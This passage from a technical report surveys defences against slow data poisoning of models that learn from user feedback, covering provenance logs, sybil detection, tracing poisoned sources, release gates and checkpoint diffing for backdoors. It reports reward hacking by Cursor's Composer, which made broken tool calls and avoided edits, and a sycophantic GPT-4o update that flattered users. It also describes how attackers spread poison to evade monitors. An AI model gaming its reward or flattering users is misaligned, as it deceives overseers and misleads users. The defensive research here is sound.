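The second line corrects the first for the labelling model's mistakes. The estimate is right on average even if that model is poor or an attacker has corrupted it, although a poor model makes the estimate noisier.

The monitor then averages these estimates over all the steps since deployment. It calculates a cautious lower limit *L*ₜ for this average, and a cautious upper limit *U*₀ for the loss under normal conditions. It raises an alarm when

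*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + *ε*,

where *ε* is the amount of deterioration that the operator is willing to tolerate. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assumptions about how the data changes. Because *U*₀ comes from data collected before deployment, this is a fixed reference, and slow deterioration can't reset it.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues used one trusted label and 15 unlabelled examples per step, and allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the model's average loss passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, and one that used only the trusted labels raised an alarm at around step 800. A third monitor, which used no trusted labels, raised no alarm during the test.

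In a test on a question-answering language model, the questions became harder from step 200, and the average loss passed the limit at step 280. Trusted labels alone triggered the alarm at step 530. Adding unlabelled data, with labels supplied by a model, brought the alarm forward to around step 500, or about 450 with a more capable labelling model. Most of the benefit therefore came from having some trusted labels, and the unlabelled data made detection modestly faster.

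Averaging over the whole period since deployment also makes the monitor slow to detect a decline that follows a long period of good performance. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 1,000 steps, then a 20% error rate, and the operator tolerates an average of 15%. The average doesn't reach 15% for another 1,000 steps. Other methods, including the one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track the current risk instead, which suits an operator who needs to react to a recent decline.

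Slow-drift poisoning is again hardest to detect on rare topics. An attack that affects 0.1% of requests can raise the overall error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which most operators would tolerate. A random sample of 1,000 trusted labels would include about one example of the affected topic. The operator can improve detection by using more of the labels on topics where a wrong answer would be most harmful or most profitable to an attacker, and by setting a separate error limit for each topic. Users' ratings can't serve as trusted labels because the attacker may have submitted them.

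## Tracing training data to its sources

A batch of planted ratings can match ordinary ratings in content and still come from an unusual set of accounts. To notice this, an operator needs provenance, a record of where each training example came from and what happened to it before training. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the operator can use the same record to find what else it contributed and which checkpoints were trained on its data.

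### What the record needs to hold

For a single thumbs-up on a coding assistant's answer, a useful record would hold the following.

| Field | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Account, its age, and how the user proved their identity | Count contributions per user and compare new accounts with old ones |
| Device and network address | Find accounts that share equipment |
| Client version | Find reports from modified or outdated clients |
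| Time, by the client's clock and by the server's | Find bursts, regular intervals and implausible delays |
| Identifier of the answer, and the checkpoint that produced it | Confirm that this account really received this answer |
| Each transformation, with the version of the software that did it | Recompute the reward from the original event |
| Training batch and resulting checkpoint | Find every model that learned from the event |

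The last two fields are easy to lose. If a pipeline converts reactions into rewards and passes on only the numbers, an operator who later discovers a malicious account can't find its contributions in the training data. Keeping the full record takes fairly little storage. At 200 bytes per event, the 400 million daily requests that Cursor reported for Tab would need about 80 gigabytes a day.

Some of these fields are more trustworthy than others. The server itself records which account is logged in, which answer it sent and when the rating arrived. The device's description, the client version and the client's clock time come from the user's machine, so the user can falsify them. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fraudster who can misreport a credit card transaction but can't change which account it is posted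 to.

Text that describes its own origin is very weak evidence of where it came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check in most of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to a request that the system had actually made prevented this. The equivalent for telemetry is to give every answer a random identifier and accept a rating only if it carries an identifier that the server issued to that account and hasn't yet received a rating for. This stops an attacker from rating answers that never existed, though they can still request real answers and rate them dishonestly.

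### What signatures and hash chains prove

An attacker or a dishonest employee might also alter records after the server has stored them. A tamper-evident log can expose such changes by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code. Changing one character produces a very different code, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share the same code.

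1. The server computes a hash of the event together with its provenance fields.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
3. It adds the record to a log in which every entry depends on the one before. If *H* is the hash function, the code for entry *t* is *h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, recordₜ).
4. It regularly sends the latest code to a separate system that the people who run the log can't edit.
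5. Before each training run, the training program recomputes the codes, checks the signatures and stops if anything doesn't match.

The hash proves that the data hasn't changed since the server hashed it. The signature proves that someone with the private key approved it. Because the entries are chained, nobody can change, remove or reorder an old one without changing every later code. Without step 4, an insider who can rewrite the whole log and sign new entries could change an entry and recompute the chain from there. Shah and Kathrotia exclude such an insider from their threat model. They also note that a chain can't reveal events that were never logged.

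*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system of this kind that Microsoft researchers designed for whole data sets. The creator of a data set puts its hashes and a description into a file called a manifest, signs the manifest and enters it in a public ledger. Whoever trains a model first checks the data against the manifest. The system hashes large data sets in chunks, so the training program can verify the data as it streams in.

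Stokes and colleagues consider attackers who are insiders or who intercept data in transit. Signing works well against both, but it does little against an outsider who uses the product as intended. If a sybil account gives a false answer a thumbs-up, the server correctly signs a real event from a real account, and the record passes every check. Having the client sign its own reports doesn't help either if the attacker owns the computer that holds the key. A signed log does reliably show which account submitted what, and the search for dishonest sources has to start from that record.

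### Looking for concentrated influence

The simplest analysis is to count how much of the data each source contributed. Suppose a cycle contains 10,000 ratings, of which 100 are poisoned, and each honest account gave one rating. If all the poisoned ratings came from one account, it contributed 100 times as much as any other and would top a list sorted by number of ratings. A standard measure of concentration is the "effective number" of sources, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each account's share of the ratings. Here it is about 5,000, half of what it would be if 10,000 accounts had given one rating each.

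If 100 sybil accounts each gave one poisoned rating, the effective number is exactly 10,000. The attacker's share and the effect on the model may be the same as before, but no per-account count can reveal the attack.

The operator can still group accounts by other fields. Suppose 5% of honest ratings come from accounts less than a week old, and all 100 sybil accounts are that new. New accounts then supply 5.95% of the 10,000 ratings, which is 4.4 standard errors above normal. If the attack concerns a topic with only 200 honest ratings, new accounts supply 37% of that topic's ratings, which is 25 standard errors above normal. An attacker who opens the accounts a few months early avoids this test. They must also keep the accounts from sharing devices, network addresses or payment cards, and each of these precautions takes money or time.

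Timing can also link accounts. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for feedback that arrives in bursts or at fixed intervals, which suggests a script, and for sudden jumps in ratings from one region or range of network addresses. They also suggest checking whether a single customer or access key accounts for most of a metric, such as 90% of the reported failures of one tool. These checks should catch careless automation, but a patient attacker can randomise the timing and keep the volume low.

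Slow poisoning is vulnerable to long-term records because the attacker has to keep contributing. If 100 sybil accounts submit a total of 100 ratings per cycle for 50 cycles, each account averages 50 ratings on the same obscure topic. This pattern is obvious in the running totals, even though it can't be seen within a single cycle. To keep every account at no more than two ratings on the topic, the attacker would need 2,500 accounts. Long-term records therefore make a slow campaign harder to run, even if they don't reveal it.

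Compromised honest accounts are harder to find than sybils. An attacker who steals passwords, or persuades people to install a malicious extension, gets accounts with years of normal history, separate devices and real payment details. The only unusual sign may be a change in an account's behaviour, such as a sudden interest in a library it had never used. The owners may also keep using their accounts, which hides the planted reactions among honest ones. Removing such an account's entire history would discard a lot of good data.

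### Checking one signal against another

Telemetry usually contains several traces of the same event, and a false report may not match the others. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events that clients sent with those that the analytics system received. Differences can reveal tampering in transit, but they also arise when a connection fails or a laptop goes offline. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker controls the client, because both records then contain the same false report.

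A more useful check compares the client's report with data the server observes separately. If the server sent an account 1,000 suggestions and the client reports 1,200 acceptances, at least 200 are false. A code-completion service also receives the code around the cursor with every new request. An accepted suggestion should usually appear there, unless the user soon deleted it or moved to another file. An account whose accepted suggestions almost never appear in its later code is probably not being used to write software. To pass this test, an attacker has to simulate whole programming sessions, which is much harder than sending false acceptances.

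Signals from outside the product are better still. In the earlier travel agent example, real customers of the scam flight provider would ask for refunds and dispute charges with their banks. High ratings together with many disputes are suspicious, and the attacker can't easily suppress disputes by other people. But disputes may arrive many update cycles after the ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether answers that a safety classifier scores poorly receive unusually high rewards. A coding service could run the same check using a scanner for known security flaws. This would catch the reward for insecure code in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, but it wouldn't show whether the feedback was malicious, because honest users also accept insecure code that works.

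### Training with and without a source

An operator can also test whether a source makes the model worse. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed grouping the training data by its source, such as the device that sent it. For each device, their method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without that device's data. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted test set, the method discards the device's data.

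One filter groups training data by source device and tests each group. It was evaluated on simple classifiers with simulated devices, some of which sent only poisoned data. In the main experiment, 200 of the 1,000 training points were poisoned, which reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The filter began to help with at least 120 trusted test points, and with 280 it did nearly as well as perfect removal of the poison. An older method that evaluates training points individually performed poorly however many trusted points it had, because one poisoned point barely changes a model, while a whole device's worth changes it measurably. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the filter was close to perfect with 150 trusted points.

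A variant works without any trusted data. It splits each device's data between a training set and a test set, and judges a device by removing its data from both, so that a malicious device cannot influence its own test. In a small demonstration by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison from only the training set moved the classifier's boundary almost to the correct place, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test set still contained poisoned answers. Removing those as well raised measured accuracy to 93%.

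The filter was much less reliable in other settings. In one, with 30% of the devices compromised, it raised accuracy from 50% to 73%, but a model trained only on honest data reached 93%. With 10% compromised, the filter did slightly worse than no defence, at 83% compared with 86%, presumably because it discarded honest devices. The attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the tests don't show whether the filter would catch a targeted bias.

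Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently, and left collusion to future work. This gap is serious for slow-drift poisoning because an attacker would naturally use many accounts. Suppose a backdoor planted through telemetry needed 250 poisoned examples, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and 300 accounts contributed one each. Removing any one account would leave 299 examples, so the backdoor would still work and no account would appear responsible.

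Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this in *UTrace*. The training loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned data is a weighted sum of the loss on each part. If one setting of the model's parameters minimises both losses, it also minimises the sum, whatever the proportions. A backdoor can meet this condition because clean inputs don't contain the trigger. Removing one of several poisoned sources then changes the proportions but not the best model. Real training only approximates this, but the result explains why testing accounts one at a time can fail completely.

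The operator therefore has to leave out all the attacker's accounts at once, which means guessing which accounts belong together. Shared devices, sign-up dates and rating patterns can suggest groups. Each group requires another training run, so a company could not do this for each of its users every five hours, but it might test a few dozen suspicious groups on a smaller copy of the model.

### Tracing a bad answer back to the data

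Once someone has noticed a specific bad answer, the operator can work backwards from it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for classifiers that gradually eliminates training data that didn't cause the error. The method estimates how forgetting each example would change the model's weights, and sorts the examples into two clusters based on these estimates. It then adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, that cluster wasn't responsible and the method sets it aside. It repeats the process on the remaining data until it can't remove any more.

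Shan and colleagues tested a tracing method against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. In every test, at least 98.4% of the examples the method blamed were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours, on data sets of up to 2.6 million images. The attacks that used false labels poisoned 10% of the training data by default, far more than a slow attacker would need, judging by the experiments on language models. The method needs the complete training set.

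*UTrace* traces errors to contributors instead of individual examples. Rose and colleagues designed it for organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. It relies on gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example would push the model's weights. Training on a planted example should push in nearly the same direction as training on the bad answer itself. The method therefore saves checkpoints during training, and scores each training example *z* against the bad answer *b* by

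sum over saved checkpoints of *η* × cos(gradient for *z*, gradient for *b*),

where *η* is the learning rate at that checkpoint and the cosine is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A contributor's score is the average of its highest-scoring examples, usually the top 32, so that honest data doesn't hide a few planted examples. For a given checkpoint, an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies other contributors supplied. This avoids the main weakness of leaving out one source at a time.

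The main tests had ten contributors, one to four of them malicious. The table shows the percentage of malicious contributors that *UTrace* identified, compared with a method that makes the model forget each contributor in turn. Rose and colleagues set the accusation thresholds so that about one ordinary error in 1,000 would lead to a false accusation.

| Attack on an image classifier | *UTrace*, one malicious | *UTrace*, four malicious | Forgetting, one malicious | Forgetting, four malicious |
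|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| False labels for one small group of images | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Subtle changes, correct labels, one target image | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Subtle changes, correct labels, hidden trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Both methods identified the crude attack, although the forgetting method wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of honest contributors. For the subtler attacks, accuracy fell sharply as the poison was spread across more contributors. Both methods still tended to rank malicious contributors above honest ones, so a trace could help an investigator decide whom to examine first even when it couldn't justify an accusation.

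Attackers could also easily evade the forgetting method. When the attacker added random labels to the examples with the visible trigger, the method found 22% of malicious contributors when there was one and none when there were four. *UTrace* still found more than 95% in both cases.

Telemetry would be a much harder test. A deployed product may have hundreds of thousands of small contributors instead of ten large ones. *UTrace* worked less well when it averaged fewer than 16 examples per contributor, and a sybil account might supply only one example. Honest telemetry is also very uneven across topics. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that *Poison Forensics* and the gradient method that *UTrace* builds on performed worse on unbalanced training data.

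None of these studies traced an answer from a large generative model. Rose and colleagues came closest, with a test on a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. *UTrace* identified 81% of malicious contributors when a particular writing style was the trigger, compared with 5% for the forgetting method. A classifier's mistake is a single wrong label, but a coding assistant's bad recommendation may be one line in a long, otherwise useful answer, and someone has to isolate that line before a gradient comparison is very informative.

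Repeated updates also make tracing harder. At five hours a cycle, a model goes through 432 cycles in 90 days, and the planted examples may be spread across all of them. Tracing only the latest cycle would miss early poison that makes later poison more effective, as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Rose and colleagues also warn that evenly spaced checkpoints may miss the period when the model learned the behaviour.

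A malicious report of a bad answer could also lead tracing to incriminate an innocent contributor, so Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report bad answers are honest. The operator of a public product can't assume this and should reproduce a reported error before blaming anyone for it.

### When the records are gone

Operators often delete the records needed to trace training data. Privacy rules may require them to erase a user's data on request or after a fixed period. If a company keeps account identifiers for 30 days and a campaign lasts 180, five-sixths of the evidence may be gone by the time someone notices the problem. Aggregation can remove the same information immediately. If a pipeline stores only "62% of users accepted this suggestion", investigators can't later tell whether one group of accounts created that majority.

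One compromise is to replace each account identifier with a keyed hash, a code computed from the identifier and a secret key. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this for sensitive identifiers in agent logs. The same account always produces the same code, so the operator can still count its contributions over time without storing its name. But anyone with the key can test whether a code belongs to a known account, so the record isn't anonymous. Changing the key every month improves privacy, but it also prevents the operator from keeping the long-term totals that reveal repeated contributions.

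Rose and colleagues propose keeping compressed gradients instead of the original data. During training, the system multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving how closely it aligns with other gradients. If a cycle has a million examples and the system keeps 1,000 two-byte numbers for each, it needs two gigabytes per saved checkpoint. Saving one checkpoint from each of 432 cycles would take 864 gigabytes, which is affordable for a large company. Whether an operator may legally keep a gradient after deleting the data that produced it may depend on how much of that data someone could reconstruct.

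### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint guidance on AI data security with partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to log the path that data takes through an AI system, and to keep a signed provenance database to which users can add entries but not change old ones (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). They also say that whoever revises a data set should sign the revision, and that the training program should check the database's certificate before each run and abort if the check fails.

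The guidance on user feedback applies directly to telemetry. It asks organisations to protect feedback to the same standard as other training data and to retest the system whenever they add more, which for telemetry means every update cycle. The advice to use only authoritative sources where possible fits less well, because the purpose of telemetry is to learn from ordinary users. The guidance also notes, when discussing signed labels on media files, that such metadata can't by itself show whether the content is true.

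According to CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security*, the guidance's rule of thumb is that a slow decline in performance points to drift and a sharp change to poisoning. The rule probably works for crude attacks, but a slow-drift attacker aims to produce the same gradual decline that the rule attributes to drift. The rule would also make sudden but legitimate drift look like poisoning. Mistaking poisoning for drift is the more dangerous error, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which in a slow campaign contains the poison.

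## Comparing each checkpoint with earlier ones

Even if planted data gets past the monitors and nobody can trace it, it still has to change the model to help the attacker. Operators usually keep old checkpoints, so they can look for that change by comparing the newest checkpoint with earlier ones. They can compare the models' behavior, weights, or activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input).

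### The arithmetic of a release gate

Most operators already compare behaviour through a release gate. A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one lets small losses add up. If it allows accuracy to drop by 0.3 percentage points per release, accuracy could fall by 43 points over the 144 releases that fit into 30 days at Cursor's pace.

The gate couldn't enforce such a tight limit anyway. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

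√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy is about 1.3 points. If the two checkpoints answer separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. With that much noise, the gate would block an unchanged model 43% of the time and a model that had really lost 0.3 points 50% of the time. An operator would soon tire of blocking nearly half of all harmless releases and loosen the limit.

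*BRIDGE* (2026) explains that researchers who study the approval of medical device updates call this problem "bio-creep", the risk that approving too many changes slowly degrades performance, even without an attacker.

### Using the same questions and an older checkpoint

Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. If *A* and *B* are the two models' scores on a question, then

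Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

Consecutive checkpoints mostly fail on the same questions, so the covariance between their scores is large and cancels most of the noise in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra questions.

Suppose a new checkpoint gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 9 right that the old one got wrong. The other 979 questions cancel out. The standard error of the difference is now 0.46 points, and reaching the same precision with a separate set of questions for each checkpoint would take about 15 times as many questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an exact test that uses only the disagreements and calculates how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided split. Twelve or more heads in 21 tosses happens a third of the time,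 so the test still can't distinguish a single step of 0.3 points from chance.

The operator can detect the steps by comparing the new checkpoint with a fixed ancestor, a trusted checkpoint that stays the same. After ten of the attacker's releases, or about two days, the total loss is three points. If the two models disagree on 100 questions, 65 will be newly wrong and 35 newly right. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this bad would occur about 0.2% of the time.

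Using the same test questions for every checkpoint doesn't fix which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that tests every version of a text classifier on the same stored inputs. In a trial with four successive versions, it flagged 16 regressions in behaviour that standard benchmark scores did not show, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. But it compared each version with the one before, so losses too small to flag could add up over successive versions.

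*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a project in which a small model trains on problems it proposes itself. Its gate keeps the test suite from every earlier release and requires that accuracy on each suite drop by no more than five points. Such a rule limits the total loss on a suite to five points if the drop is measured from the score of the release that the suite came from. If the drop is measured from the previous release instead, losses can add up over successive releases.

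A fixed ancestor becomes less useful over time. Suppose 5% of the test questions go out of date in three months because software libraries change their interfaces. A model that has correctly learned the new answers then scores about five points lower than the ancestor, the same drop as 17 of the attacker's steps would cause. The paired comparison also gets noisier. Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on 32% of the questions, and pairing helps less as the disagreement approaches that figure.

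The operator can retire outdated questions and adopt a newer checkpoint as the ancestor, but this has the same drawback as replacing reference data. If the gate allows two points of drift from the ancestor and the operator replaces the ancestor every month, the model can drift 24 points in a year. It makes sense to keep the oldest ancestor for questions whose answers shouldn't change, such as whether code should check a server's security certificate.

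### Failing to find a loss and ruling one out

A release gate can ask whether there is evidence that the new model is worse, or whether there is evidence that it isn't. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how much this choice matters. Let *D* be the measured change in the score, *σ* its standard error, *ε* the loss that the operator tolerates, and *z* a constant that sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). A gate that looks for evidence of harm releases the model if

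*D* + *zσ* ≥ −*ε*.

A gate that demands evidence of safety, called a non-inferiority test, releases it only if

*D* − *zσ* ≥ −*ε*.

More noise makes the first condition easier to meet and the second one harder. An operator who uses the first condition can therefore make releases easier by testing less. In the example with separate sets of questions, a model that had lost 0.3 points would meet the first condition 95% of the time.

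In one of their simulations, a model had become worse by 0.022 on one of 32 groups of test cases, and the gate tolerated 0.02. With 512 cases per group, the first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002, so the result is weak evidence about large regressions, but a slow attacker would aim for losses of about this size.

The second rule blocks many good models if the test is small. With 1,000 paired questions and a tolerance of 0.3 points, it would release an unchanged model about one time in six. Releasing it 90% of the time would take roughly 20,000 questions per cycle. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on real models that classify handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because there was too little test data.

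Using a fixed ancestor makes the second rule practical because the tolerance can be wider. Suppose the gate allows a total loss of two points against the ancestor, the test has 4,000 questions, and the models disagree on 10% of them. A model as good as the ancestor passes 99% of the time, and one that has lost two points passes 5% of the time. The operator can store the ancestor's answers, so the test needs only 4,000 new answers every five hours, or 19,200 a day.

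That 5% applies to each attempt, so if an attacker produced a model at the limit in all 144 cycles of a month, about seven would pass by chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian found a similar problem when an operator tests many candidates on the same data and releases any that pass. With 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. A stricter threshold for each candidate reduced this to 3%.

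### Two models that drifted without an attacker

This arithmetic holds only if the test measures whatever is changing. In two well-documented cases, a model that learned from its users changed in ways its developer hadn't planned to measure, even though nobody was attacking it.

One case is Composer, Cursor's coding model, which calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues report that the training program originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while discarding the example is worth 0, so training favours the broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

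The other flaw was harder to notice. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often right, but the reward never began to favour editing again, however rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues write that without intervention, the rate of editing falls precipitously. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

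Cursor could catch this because it tracked a simple measure of behaviour, the percentage of responses with edits, over many checkpoints. A test of whether the edits were correct might have missed the problem, since the model was avoiding the edits most likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose this kind of cheating because they are less forgiving than a benchmark. That protection is weaker when an attacker supplies some of the user feedback.

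The other case is GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared the next day and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

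OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release:

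| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed data sets | Generally good results, but none of the tests for deployment tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who talked to the model before launch | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests were not independent of the training. Their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added as a reward, so a model that has learned to please raters should score well on them.

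This change came in one large step, and OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release. If the same change had been spread over a hundred small releases, the expert testers would have had much less to notice each time, unless they could compare each release with an old version. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

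### Reading paired outputs for unexpected changes

Tests with right and wrong answers can't detect a shift between two acceptable answers. If a coding model starts to recommend one working library instead of another, its accuracy stays the same. To detect the shift, the operator can give the new checkpoint and an earlier one the same few thousand prompts and compare the answers. For known risks, such as the choice of library, it is enough to count how often each option appears in each checkpoint's answers.

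A language model can look for unknown changes by reading pairs of outputs from the two checkpoints and describing any systematic difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a more complicated one that analyses text with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An improved version of the simpler approach did about as well and typically described the differences at a more general level.

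Probabilities can reveal a shift before the wording changes. Suppose the model's chance of naming the attacker's library rises from 10% to 20%, but the usual library is still the most likely answer. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its output doesn't change. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that runs the earlier and later models on unrelated text and finds the words whose scores rise most often. Those words can reveal what the later model was trained on.

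Each of these comparisons needs a noise floor, which the operator can measure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively, when asked again. Both rates exceed the 2.1% disagreement between successive checkpoints in the earlier example.

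Kaplan built a test of a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts human oversight, and checked that the test showed no difference between two samples from an unchanged model. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. The change was concentrated in particular tendencies, so a single overall score would have missed it.

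One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who tests a model only in its default setting could miss drift that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

### Measuring how the weights moved

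An operator can compare weights without having to choose the right prompts. The operator subtracts the old weights from the new ones and examines the difference, Δ*W*, which takes little computing. In the accumulative attack described earlier, the weights reached a dangerous state while accuracy stayed steady, so evidence of the attack was present in the weights before it appeared in the accuracy scores.

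The size of Δ*W* is the simplest measurement, but it is a poor guide to slow poisoning. Suppose each honest update moves the weights by one unit in an unrelated direction, and the attacker adds 0.02 units in one fixed direction each time. Unrelated steps partly cancel, so after 144 updates the honest movement is about 12 units, the square root of 144. The attacker's steps add up to 2.9 units. The total distance from the ancestor is 12.3 units instead of 12, an increase of about 3% that nobody would notice. But the attacker's direction now accounts for almost a quarter of the length of the total change, compared with 2% in a single update. Honest updates are not really unrelated, because users keep teaching the model similar things, so the real contrast would probably be smaller.

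Experiments have given mixed results on whether the size of a weight update reveals harmful training. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in agents that call tools, found that poisoned fine-tuning changed the distribution of weights 1.25 to 1.95 times as much as harmless fine-tuning with the same number of steps. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that update size poorly separated harmful from harmless training, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful update ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The *SilentCall* result also relies on a matching harmless run, which an operator who trains on live telemetry doesn't have.

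Bao and colleagues did much better with direction. They first fine-tuned copies of a model purely on complying with harmful requests, and other copies purely on refusals or ordinary tasks. Averaging the weight changes gives a harmful reference *μ*₁ and a harmless reference *μ*₂. Their method, TRACE, then finds the non-negative numbers *a* and *b* that make

*a**μ*₁ + *b**μ*₂

as close as possible to the update in question. Its score is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the harmful part of the mixture. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, the AUROC was 0.995 across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Updates that taught models to refuse the same requests scored low, so TRACE was responding to what the model learned to do and not just to the topic.

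The main drawback is the training required to make the references. Bao and colleagues needed four to eight runs for each of the three kinds of data. TRACE also finds only the kinds of change it has references for. On backdoors with a trigger, its AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing. Adding a reference for that kind of backdoor raised it to 0.721, which is still too low to rely on.

Weight differences can also help to monitor a model in use. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of Δ*W* in each layer. They recorded how strongly ordinary prompts activate each direction and flagged any input outside the normal range. In eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, this flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words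 were common in ordinary traffic.

The method detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it. Each flagged input also widens the normal range, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may not get another. A targeted bias would be harder to catch than a trigger, because ordinary questions would activate it constantly and become part of the normal range.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find a backdoor before release. The backdoor made a very small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. A script made a one-page list of the words most affected by each update's weight changes. A language model then read the list and a short brief on what the update was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. At Cursor's pace of updates, that false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a month.

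The same reader did at least as well with evidence that is easier to get. It flagged 46 of the 47 when shown how the two models' outputs differed on six ordinary coding tasks. The gap was much larger for LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that changes a model through small added matrices. The reader found 41 of 48 LoRA backdoors from the outputs and none from the weights. So weight comparison is worth adding to behavioural tests, but these results don't justify replacing those tests.

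The brief is also hard to supply for a model that learns from telemetry, because users' behavior determines what changes. Unlike a team that orders a particular update, an operator who trains on last night's clicks can only write the brief in general terms, such as "no new preference for particular web addresses".

### Comparing activations

Activation comparisons, part of a field called model diffing, involve running both models on the same text and comparing their internal activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a simple version in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and translated the result into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary",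 although the web text had nothing to do with baking. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data.

In a test on 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, a language-model agent with access to these readings identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

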